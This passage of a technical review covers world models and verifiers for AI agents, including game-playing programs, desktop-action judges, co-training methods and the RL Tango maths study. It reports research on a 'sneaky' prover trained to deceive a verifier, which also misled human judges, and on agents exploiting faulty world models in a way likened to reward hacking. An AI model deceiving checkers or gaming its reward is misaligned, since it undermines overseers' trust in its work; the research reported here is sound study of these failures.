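LGWM's task is also easier than verifying business advice, because LGWM gives its score after the result has appeared. It can stop an agent from typing a password into a fake page, but it cannot judge beforehand whether the agent should make the tap that opens the page.

### Writing a program of an unfamiliar game

Apps resemble one another, so recordings of some apps can teach a model what to expect from others. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games, offers much less to go on. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and comes without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Its score on each completed level depends on how many actions it takes:

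level score = 100 × (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115

An agent that takes 80 actions on a level with a human baseline of 40 scores 25, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested whether an agent plays better if it has to write its own world model. In the fullest version of the system, the agent writes a Python program that sets up each level, calculates what each action does and draws the resulting grid. It also writes a planner that uses the program to search for a winning sequence of actions.

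A replay tool then runs the program on the actions the agent has already taken, starting from level 1, and compares each predicted grid with the recorded one, cell by cell. If a block stops at a wall in the program but passed through it in the game, the mismatch shows the agent which rule to fix. Replaying uses no actions in the real game, so it doesn't lower the score. A second tool checks that the planner's solutions to completed levels win in the program.

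The recorded game is the ground truth for the world model, which the agent can use to check its plans. A perfect replay shows only that the world model matches what has happened so far, so the model could still be wrong about a door that the agent has never opened.

Rodionov compared this version with three simpler ones on 25 public games. One dropped the replay check and its supporting templates and tools. Another also dropped the regular prompts to simplify the program. The simplest required only written notes about how the game works. The average scores were:

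| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Removing the replay check lowered the score by 8.6, 0.6, 7.3 and 1.7 points in the four settings. Removing the program had no consistent effect, since the agent with notes alone beat the agent with an unsimplified, unchecked program in three of the four settings. The agent with notes alone scored 2.3 to 13.1 points below the full version. The full version scored highest in every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as notes alone, with tokens weighted by price.

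Each agent played each game only once, so chance could account for some of these differences. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the full version got stuck on one game and scored 4.76 on it, while the notes-only agent scored 90.56. A perfect score on that game would have raised the full version's average by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead over the notes-only agent in that setting.

A stronger model could finish every game without maintaining a program. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels while keeping only notes. It scored 95.97, against 98.77 for the full version, and used less than a third as many tokens. At extra high effort the full version's lead was larger, 98.97 to 92.34, and only the full version completed every level. The agent with notes may still have made predictions, because all the agents could run Python and it could write a short program whenever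 it needed one and then discard it. The experiment tested whether an agent benefits from having to maintain an explicit world model throughout the game.

### Accurate models and poor play

The replay check rewards a program for predicting the game correctly, and better predictions might lead to better play. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) measured prediction and play separately on the same 25 games, using Claude Opus 4.8. For prediction, it recorded how often the program available before each move correctly predicted the next grid.

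| Who writes the program | Correct predictions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 79.07 |
| The agent, when it chooses | 13.9% | 85.36 |
| A separate builder, when the agent asks | 16.2% | 88.49 |
| A separate builder, called automatically when a check fails | 88.1% | 83.07 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but scored lower than either arrangement that let the agent decide. The number of calls to the language model may partly explain the lower score. The system called its builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 when the agent had to ask, and five games ended because the system used up its allowance of calls. Lehmann and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, so the order of the three arrangements with programs could also change if the runs were repeated.

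One game shows more directly how an accurate model can fail to help. The agent had to move blocks with a gripper, and its builder wrote a program that repeatedly reproduced every observed move. But the agent had never completed a level, so it had not seen what winning looked like. It guessed the goal from a picture on the display, found a long plan that reached this goal in the program, and carried it out. When nothing happened, it guessed again. It took 314 actions without completing a level. In the formula V = E[U(outcome)], the agent had the right probabilities but the wrong U. With automatic repair, the same model completed all eight levels of this game, so the goal could be found.

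In November 2026 Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), running every arrangement three times. All the averages were between 98.68 and 100, even when no program was required. An explicit world model is therefore no longer necessary for finishing these games, though it still slightly reduces the number of actions. The GPT models took 4% to 6% fewer actions with a separate builder than without a program. The Claude models almost never used the modelling tools unless the system called the builder for them. When it did, they took 6% to 14% fewer actions than without a program, at about three times the cost.

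### Choosing an action before taking it

An agent can also use a world model to compare actions before taking one. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), the agent proposes five actions, the world model predicts the screen that each would produce, and the agent takes the action whose predicted screen best fits the task. If this raises the agent's success rate, the improvement may come from the predictions, the extra candidate actions, or the judge that chooses between them.

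*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) separated these effects by giving the judge perfect predictions. At each step of a desktop task, the agent proposed three actions. The researchers saved the virtual machine's state, then tried each action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. The judge could therefore see what would really happen, up to three steps ahead. The agent and the judge also had a tutorial for each of the 360 tasks. An annotator found some of these tutorials online and tested them, and Gemini wrote the others after searching the web.

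With Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge, and up to 50 steps for each task, the success rates were:

- 51.7% with a tutorial but no judge
- 57.4% with a tutorial and a judge
- 57.5% to 58.0% when the judge also saw the real future screens
- 51.5% to 54.0% when it instead read a language model's descriptions of the future screens.

Judging the candidates helped, but also showing the judge what would happen next added almost nothing. The newer Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, with 71.0% for the judge alone and 70.1% to 72.3% when it was given real future screens.

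Looking ahead did help when there was no tutorial. A tutorial describes the steps of a task and often what each one does, so the judge could rely on the tutorial author's knowledge of the software, much as a verifier of business advice could rely on experienced shopkeepers. The result is compatible with the weak claim, but it does count against adding an explicit simulator when good instructions are available. Nguyen and colleagues also examined the failures and found a problem that a better world model could not fix: the judge often did not recognise a finished task, or progress towards one, even when it saw what would actually happen.

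*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found a similar weakness in two world models for navigation and for handling objects. Both score a sequence of actions by how close the predicted result is to a picture of the goal. The researchers carried out the sequences each planner had considered, including those it had rejected. Choosing actions by score worked better than chance on three of four simulated tasks, but the planners often rejected a sequence that would have succeeded.

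### Imagined views and random choices

The same problem can arise when the output is an answer instead of an action. In *MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model that also reads images answered questions about the space shown in a photograph, such as how the scene would look after a turn to the left. A video generator served as the world model and drew what a camera would see after various short movements. The language model scored each generated view for helpfulness and used the best ones to answer. Yang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on the SAT benchmark by an average of about 8 percentage points across several models.

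*Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this gain came from the verifier's scoring by choosing imagined views at random instead. On 150 questions about real photographs, the model answered 41.3% correctly without imagined views. It answered 63.3% to 67.3% correctly with views chosen by MindJourney's verifier, depending on how many views it kept, and 63.3% to 66.0% with randomly chosen views. The imagined views helped, but choosing them with the verifier rather than at random raised the best score by only two questions out of 150.

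These figures are for a single round of imagined movement. After a second round, MindJourney's scorer beat random choice in three of four settings, once by 12 points, so it had some value. It is also uncertain how much the imagined views themselves help. Without them, the same language model scored 59.3% in Yang and colleagues' test but 41.3% in Jha and colleagues' test, and the higher score leaves much less room for improvement.

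Jha and colleagues then designed a verifier that makes more specific judgements. It writes a few short claims about each imagined view, such as "the chair moved out of the frame on the left", and checks each one against the image. A view scores highly if the image supports most of its claims and the verifier is confident in its checks. After one round, this verifier raised accuracy to between 65.3% and 72.7%. After two rounds, its best result was slightly below MindJourney's.

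On MMSI-Bench, a harder benchmark where questions depend on fine details and exact positions, none of the verifiers improved consistently as the model kept more views. Accuracy stayed between about 26% and 36%, and choosing at random would often have done as well. Jha and colleagues suspect that the video generator blurred the details that mattered. If so, even an excellent verifier would have had little useful information.

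### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

World models can also rank whole pieces of work, such as patches that fix bugs in software. The usual way to check a patch is to run the project's tests, but this requires an environment with the right software installed, and building one for each of thousands of projects takes a lot of work. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces those environments with language models. A simple program still carries out the agent's searches and edits exactly, but a language model predicts the output when the agent runs its code. Once the agent submits a patch, a second language model predicts a report on each test and then gives a verdict of pass or fail.

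Their trained agent fixed 55.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems. When it produced eight patches for each bug and the second language model chose among them, the figure rose to 68.2%, a much larger gain than looking ahead brought in the desktop tasks. However, Sun and colleagues give that language model the tests and a patch known to be correct, as well as the agent's patch, so its task is close to marking with an answer key. Running the tests would also settle each question exactly, so the world model saves money but doesn't provide a judgement that would be unavailable without it.

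### When there is no single next state

In all these experiments, researchers could determine the right prediction, because a tap leads to a particular screen, a move leads to a particular grid, and a patch either passes its tests or fails. World models of text often can't be checked this way. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* says that correctness for these models is "subjective and semantic", and that a situation rarely has only one right next state.

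If the shop emailed its customers about a sale, one might buy three candles, another might complain about getting too many emails, and most would not reply. A verifier that measured the distance from a single predicted reply, as LGWM does for screens, would flag ordinary replies as suspicious. A better model would assign a probability to each kind of reply, but the owner would need many replies to check those probabilities.

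Replaying the past is also less useful for the shop than for a game. Suppose candles were priced at £10 in every week of the shop's records. One model of the customers predicts that a cut to £9 would raise sales to 150, and another predicts 110. Both fit the records equally well and differ only in what they predict for the price cut the owner is considering. An agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game can find out which of two such models is right with one move, because the game always responds in the same way. The owner would have to try the lower price, and the result would be noisy.

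Before developers can train a world model for research reports, they have to choose which outcome it should predict. It could predict the rating that experts give a report now, or the number of researchers who build on it over the next five years. The right choice isn't obvious, and a report that does well on one measure may do badly on the other.

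## Training an agent together with its world model

An agent learning by trial and error produces a record of what each of its actions led to. Reinforcement learning normally uses this record only to work out which actions earned a reward. But the agent can also learn from the record to predict the results of its actions, which makes the agent its own world model.

### Learning from what followed each action

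Suppose an agent in a text game types "open fridge", and the game replies that the fridge contains a tomato. If the agent later fails its task, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the command less likely and takes nothing from the reply. Yet the reply shows exactly what opening the fridge does. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use such replies as training targets. Their method, PaW, trains one language model on a combined loss:

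L = L_RL + λ L_WM

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to the observation that followed each action. Both terms update the same parameters, and λ sets the weight of the second. The model already has to read the observations to choose its later actions, so the second term adds only about 2% to training time. After training, the agent acts without writing out any predictions.

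PaW sets λ separately for each group of attempts at the same task. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, λ is 0.75, and if six succeed, it is 0.25. Prediction therefore gets more weight on tasks where the agent rarely earns a reward.

Many observations contain details that nobody could predict, such as product codes. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared, the usual loss is −log p. Its gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts the model, has size 1 − p, so it is largest for these unpredictable tokens. PaW instead uses a loss of 1 − p, whose gradient has size p(1 − p). For a token with p = 0.01, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also ignores any token with p above 0.2, because the model has already learned it well enough.

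Lu and colleagues tested PaW on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, an imitation shopping site where the agent must buy an item that fits a request. A program marks success in both. The baselines were GRPO and GIGPO, a variant that also compares actions taken in the same state. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
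|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GIGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GIGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

On questions that the agent answers by searching a collection of documents, the gains were smaller, at 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Lu and colleagues repeated the first row with corrupted data to check whether any extra training on text would help. When they shuffled the observations so that they no longer matched the actions, success was 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. With random tokens as targets, it was 69.8% and 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO alone. Most of the gain therefore came from learning which result follows which action. The choice of loss also mattered. With −log p, success fell to 68.5% and 57.2%, lower than with GRPO alone.

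The largest gain was on WebShop, where PaW raised Llama 3.2-3B's success rate from 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2%. GRPO alone did poorly because it learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, and there are none when every attempt fails. With PaW, the model could also learn from the results of its failed attempts until some succeeded.

In PaW, the world model is part of the generator, and the verifier is still an automatic score. The results show that learning to predict helps an agent act, but not that a verifier needs a world model.

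### Which results are worth predicting

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that type commands into a computer terminal. On TerminalBench-2.0, Qwen3-8B solved 5.17% of the tasks after training with ECHO, against 2.70% with GRPO alone. Qwen3-14B solved 10.79% with ECHO, against 5.17% with GRPO alone. ECHO made little difference to a version of the 8B model that had first imitated about 15,000 expert demonstrations (7.64% against 7.87%).

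They also measured how well the agents predicted the results of another model's commands. On tasks like those in training, ECHO cut the 8B model's average prediction loss from 0.29 to 0.07. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, although it raised success on those tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. So an agent can become much more competent without getting better at writing out what will happen next. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which is about what an agent's choices encode, but it is a reason not to treat competence as evidence of an explicit simulator.

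Too much weight on prediction can make the agent worse at its task. ECHO uses −log p with a weight of 0.05. At a weight of 0.2, some agents produced terminal output that was easy to predict but useless for the task. PaW's weight can be as high as 1, which may partly explain why −log p did so badly there.

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8B agent for 100 more steps on prediction alone, without a reward. With attempts containing invalid commands removed, success rose by 10.0 points on Python scripting tasks and 5.2 points on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. These are the best figures from each run, so they make the results look better than they are. They suspect that the Python tasks improved because Python's error messages often point to what needs fixing, whereas tasks in the third set depended more on things the terminal did not show.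 Learning without a reward would be very useful for open-ended tasks, but advising a shop is more like the third set, since the shop's winter sales don't show which piece of advice worked.

Predicting everything can also waste a small model's capacity. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. It scored 18.88% with GRPO alone, 17.71% when it also learned to predict whole search results, and 22.06% when it learned to predict only the relevant sentences. To find these sentences, the method shows the model one sentence at a time and measures how likely the agent's actual next response is given that sentence alone. It keeps the sentences that score clearly above average. If the agent's next response was a mistake, the method would keep the sentences that made that mistake more likely.

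Predicting whole results did raise an 8B model's score from 35.79% to 38.15%, but selection raised it further, to 40.48%. This fits the candle price example, where the verifier only had to predict whether sales would pass 133 a week.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

A world model can also learn to predict by reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the recorded next state, but a prediction can get nearly every token right and still be wrong about whether a door is locked. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has the world model write several complete predictions. A program scores each one against the recorded next state, and GRPO makes the accurate ones more likely.

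Here the world model is the generator, and its predictions are checked against the record of what happened. Predictions can therefore be checked even when the agent's own task is open-ended. For example, the shop's till records will eventually show whether a sales forecast was accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested this on text games with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After imitating worked examples, the model predicted 32.9% of next states correctly. Rewarding only fully correct predictions raised this to 57.0%, and a reward designed for the games raised it to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. But most of the improvement was on actions that changed nothing, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7%. On actions that changed something, accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 33.8%, well below GPT-4's 51.6%.

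They also trained a model to predict how web pages change. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of actual changes it predicted, rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. When a web agent used the model to compare actions, the agent's success rate rose from 12.06% to 14.29%. As with the game programs in *Tycho*, much better predictions improved the agent's results only modestly.

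### Finding a world model's mistakes

RLVR-World can correct a prediction only if the true result was recorded. Recording robots is slow and expensive, so researchers want to try the actions whose results the world model predicts worst. But it is hard to identify those actions before the robot has tried them.

A common approach is to train several copies of the model and look for predictions on which they disagree. Disagreement measures the model's uncertainty, but it misses errors that all the copies share. If the shop had never changed its candle price, five models trained on its records might all wrongly predict that a price cut would make no difference.

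Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, split the check into two easier questions, using Bayes' rule:

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′)

For a given state s and action a, the first factor measures whether the next state s′ is plausible, and the second measures whether the action could have led to it. Suppose a world model predicts that a robot will lift a cube by closing its gripper on the opposite side of the table from the cube. The prediction passes the first check because robots do lift cubes, but fails the second because the gripper is too far away to lift this one.

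A model can learn what is plausible from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings labelled with a robot's actions. An inverse model, which infers an action from the states before and after it, has an easier task. An action usually affects only one object, so the inverse model can ignore most of the scene.

World Action Verifier combines the checks in four steps:

1. A model trained on video proposes several plausible next states.
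2. The inverse model infers an action that could lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and the world model and inverse model train on what really happened.

The world model comes last because it is the least reliable part, and an impossible prediction from it could lead the inverse model to a wrong answer. A large difference may mean that the world model is wrong or that the inverse model inferred the wrong action, and the agent has to carry out the action to find out which.

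Across nine simulated tasks, three in a grid world and six with robot arms, the method made world models twice as data-efficient as existing methods did and improved the performance of agents trained with those models by about 22%. In the grid world, this method and an oracle that chose actions using the world model's true errors had the two lowest prediction errors. Choosing actions by the model's own uncertainty led to higher errors, especially early on.

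Liu and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified case, that inferring the action has the biggest advantage when the scene is complex, labelled data are scarce and the action has a clear effect. Customers are complex and data about them are scarce, but the effect of an action on them is often unclear. For example, a busy week in the shop could result from a price cut, a cold spell or the closure of a rival.

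### Exploiting a faulty model

In PaW and ECHO, the agent acts in the actual game or terminal, so a false prediction cannot earn it a reward. If the agent practises inside the world model instead, a false prediction can earn it a reward, because the model's predictions determine what happens. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose learned model lets an agent pass through a wall. The agent reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven, so training reinforces a route that does not exist. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it resembles reward hacking, except that the error is in the predicted events rather than in how they are scored.

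*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. For the village gift shop, a model that predicted sales of 150 at £9 would put the weekly profit at £450, above the present £400, when the real profit would be £330. The paper proves that, if an agent can vary its behaviour by arbitrarily small amounts, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same.

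The proof does not show that training will find the reversal or that the reversal will be large. A second theorem limits its size. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.01. Suppose also that one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in reality. For an agent that looks about 10 steps ahead, the two margins cannot both exceed about 0.83, out of a possible total reward of 10. For an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 50 out of 100. A model accurate enough for short plans may therefore be badly misleading about long ones.

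The usual defence is to penalise the agent for entering situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, but this also discourages it from trying anything new. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead repair the model, using judgements about which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. The judgements have to be about realism because a person asked which sequence did better at the task might choose one where the agent takes a shortcut through a wall.

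In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons spread evenly raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 93.2%. Concentrating them where copies of the model disagreed raised it to 97.2%, so disagreement can help choose what to compare, even though the copies can miss the same errors. But the comparisons came from a program that knew the true maze, and a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim the method at obvious errors, such as walking through walls, and an overestimate of candle sales would be much harder to spot.

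### Correcting the model with real results

Another way to address the risk of exploitation is to keep testing the world model against reality. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) proposes that agents practice mostly in a world model and act in the real world only occasionally, with the real results used to improve both the agent and the world model. Yang warns that agents trained with simulated customers may exploit quirks of the simulation, and recommends continually calibrating the simulation against records of real conversations.

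Under this arrangement, when an agent exploits a fault in the world model, the fault shows up as a difference between predicted and actual results. If the model predicts 150 sales and the village shop makes 110, the gap is too large to be ordinary weekly variation, and the next update should lower the forecast.

Regular updates also stop the world model from going out of date as the agent improves and reaches situations that were missing from the model's training data. *CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates a separate world model as the agent learns. The world model predicts the result of the agent's first choice of action, the agent can then revise that choice, and the real result becomes training data. Across household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks, average success was 60.2% with Qwen3-4B, against 51.5% for the best earlier method, and 72.1% against 69.5% with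 Qwen3-8B. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cautions that training both models together can be unstable, and that there is little evidence from outside web tasks.

If the rules of a domain are known, developers can write the world model as a program and avoid the errors a learned model would make. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on examples from 128 small worlds, each with its own rule for transforming lists. The model scored 40% on worlds it had not seen, compared with 6% when it was trained on examples with corrupted answers. A program could track the shop's stock and prices exactly, but nobody can write down the rules its customers follow.

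The model has to learn how customers behave from real sales, which correct only its errors about actions the agent tries. If the model wrongly predicts that a price cut will lose money, an agent that relies on it will never try the cut, and the error will remain. The agent would uncover more of these errors if it chose some actions because the model may be wrong about them, as World Action Verifier does. But each such experiment in the shop would take at least a week and might lose money.

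## RL Tango: a generator and a verifier trained together on maths with known answers

A world model of the shop can improve only as fast as real sales come in. In maths, researchers can use an answer key to find a verifier's mistakes immediately and with almost no effort, so maths is convenient for testing whether a generator and a verifier learn better together.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used co-training to make a model's solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they found that a model trained only to reach right answers on grade-school maths wrote solutions that people struggled to judge in a limited time. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a generator called the prover tries to convince a verifier. In their version, the verifier was a smaller model.

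Half the time, the prompt gives the prover a "helpful" role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier. The rest of the time, the prover has a "sneaky" role and is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. For the candle sum, a helpful prover might work out that 10% of £322 is £32.20 and arrive at £289.80. A sneaky one might write that 10% of £322 is £22.20 and arrive at £299.80, an error that a weak verifier would miss.

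In each round, the researchers train the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, each labelled using the answer key, and then train the prover against the new verifier. The sneaky prover learns to exploit whatever the verifier misses, and its solutions become training examples for the next verifier.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training progressed, but they judged the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the method had also produced a model that was better at misleading people. The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

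The researchers also prove a theorem about an idealised game in which the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. If the verifier moves first, then at equilibrium the helpful prover is always correct and always convinces the verifier, and no prover can convince the verifier that a wrong solution is correct. Real language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the researchers tested their verifiers against a limited set of attacks.

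John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, discussed training generators and verifiers together in a December 2025 interview, according to a summary on daily.dev. The interview also covered training models through games between several agents.

### Rewarding each step

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, has no sneaky role. Its verifier tells the generator which steps of a solution went wrong, and both models learn by reinforcement learning:

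1. The generator writes several solutions to a maths problem, each divided into steps.
2. The verifier comments on every step, calls it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
3. The generator earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a solution with K steps, it also earns +1/K for each step the verifier accepts and −1/K for each step it rejects.
4. The verifier earns 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if it does not, plus up to 0.8 for following the required layout.

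The generator updates three times for every update of the verifier. Nobody labels the individual steps, so the verifier never receives a direct reward for judging a step correctly.

Tango calculates one advantage from the final answers and another from the steps, then blends them:

advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1. Suppose the generator writes two solutions to the candle sum, each with four steps (Tango actually samples five solutions to each problem). One solution is right and the verifier accepts all its steps. The other reaches £299.80, and the verifier rejects only its third step. The answer rewards are 1 and 0, so the answer advantages are +1 and −1. Seven of the eight steps earn +0.25 and one earns −0.25. GRPO converts these eight rewards into +0.38 for each accepted step and −2.65 for the rejected one. Every token then gets the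 total for its own step and all later steps in its solution. For the wrong solution, the results are:

| Step | Reward | Step advantage | Blended advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × £23 = £322 | +0.25 | −1.51 | −1.05 |
| The discount is 10% of £322 | +0.25 | −1.89 | −1.09 |
| 10% of £322 is £22.20 | −0.25 | −2.27 | −1.13 |
| £322 − £22.20 = £299.80 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.86 |

GRPO alone would give every token here an advantage of −1. Tango penalises the step with the mistake most and the subtraction that follows least, which is valid given the wrong figure. It also penalises the two correct steps before the mistake, because each step's total includes the scores of later steps.

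The step rewards make a bigger difference when all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, because GRPO alone then provides no training signal. If both solutions in the example had reached the right answer and the verifier had made the same judgements, the third step would still get an advantage of −0.23. On hard problems, where all five attempts often fail, much of the verifier's contribution may come from providing this signal.

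The verifier's judgements can also be wrong, and the generator could learn to write steps that merely look correct. Tango therefore reduces α to 0.001 during training, so the step rewards guide early exploration and the answer key determines almost all of the later reward. *RL Tango* also argues that the verifier is harder to exploit because it samples its judgements partly at random, but the method does not depend on this alone because α shrinks.

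The verifier can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to count the whole numbers n for which an expression containing log n is a real number. The correct count is 901, and the generator answered 1,000. The verifier judged the solution wrong, which earns the full reward for correctness. But in its comments it confused n with log n, rejected one faulty step because of that confusion, and implied that the count should be 899. The researchers still expect the step judgements to improve, because the verifier works through the steps before giving its verdict and sounder reasoning should lead to more correct verdicts.

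### When the verifier calls everything wrong

Early in training, the generator gets most problems wrong. If 90 out of 100 solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the answer key 90% of the time without examining any solutions. With ordinary GRPO, Tango's verifier quickly fell into rejecting everything, and its step judgements became unreliable for training the generator.

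GRPO makes such a collapse hard to reverse. If all the verifier's responses reject a correct solution, they earn the same reward for correctness. Their advantages from that reward are then zero, so the verifier learns nothing from its mistake.

To prevent the collapse, Tango gives more weight in the verifier's updates to whichever kind of solution is rarer, right or wrong:

weight ∝ 1 / √(number of solutions of that kind)

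With 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts √(90/10) = 3 times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions still have three times as much total weight as the right ones, but without the weighting they would have nine times as much. A running average stops the weights from jumping between batches. The weights only help while some of the verdicts still differ, because once the verifier has collapsed, the advantages are zero and multiplying them changes nothing. The verifier also trains alone for 40 steps before it begins to guide the generator.

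### Results on maths and other reasoning tasks

The generator started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, and first imitated step-by-step solutions by a larger model. The verifier started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at maths, so any benefit from the verifier did not come from a stronger model marking the work. The researchers then trained on 455,000 maths problems with known answers, using GRPO and two other algorithms. The baselines received a reward only for the right answer. After 200 generator steps, the average accuracies were:

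| Algorithm | Maths | Maths with Tango | Other reasoning | Other reasoning with Tango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| RLOO | 37.2% | 46.7% | 57.4% | 61.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1% | 46.9% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

Across the three algorithms, the average relative gain was 25.5% on the five maths benchmarks and 7.3% on the four other benchmarks. Some of the most striking individual gains come from very few questions. With GRPO, Tango doubled accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six out of 30, with one attempt at each. The rise on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 81.4% is more reliable because it is a gain of 34 problems out of 500.

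Tango's generator also learned faster, taking 60 steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy that GRPO alone reached after 200. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because the verifier had also received about 60 updates by then (including the 40 at the start) and had to write a judgement on every solution.

*RL Tango* describes the four other benchmarks as "out-of-domain". They cover logic puzzles, the behaviour of short programs, common-sense questions and questions about tables. All four have known answers, so the gains show that training on maths carried over to other checkable tasks, but not that it would carry over to open-ended tasks such as giving winter advice or writing poems.

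The researchers tested the verifier separately on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which annotators have marked the mistakes. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that rejected everything would score zero. The benchmark's GSM8K problems are grade-school level, and its OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH problems are the hardest.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
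|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (7B) | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Tango's verifier (7B) | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (32B) | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct (72B) | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

Tango's verifier beat the 72B model on the two hardest sets but trailed it on average. The 72B model is not a very demanding standard, since a general-purpose model less than half its size had a higher average and beat Tango's verifier on every set. The improvement over a 7B model without this training is more impressive, because Tango's verifier was trained without step-level labels.

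### Comparison with a fixed verifier

These results do not show how much of the gain came from training the two models together. The researchers examined this on a much simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words ("gift shop candle" becomes "tpe"). A program can check every step, so they could directly measure how accurately the verifier judged each one. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters.

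The generator did best when both models learned. The verifier's step judgements also improved, although it was rewarded only for its overall verdicts and format. When the researchers kept the generator fixed, the verifier improved for a while and then levelled off, presumably because the generator kept making the same kinds of mistake. When they kept the verifier fixed, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps because the step rewards were inaccurate. It began to improve as α fell and the answer key determined more of the reward, but it finished below a generator trained without a verifier.

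A bad fixed verifier can therefore be worse than none. But the fixed verifier in this test had learned little more than the required format. The experiment did not include a verifier that had learned to judge solutions well and was then frozen, so it does not separate the benefit of training a verifier from the benefit of training it alongside the generator.

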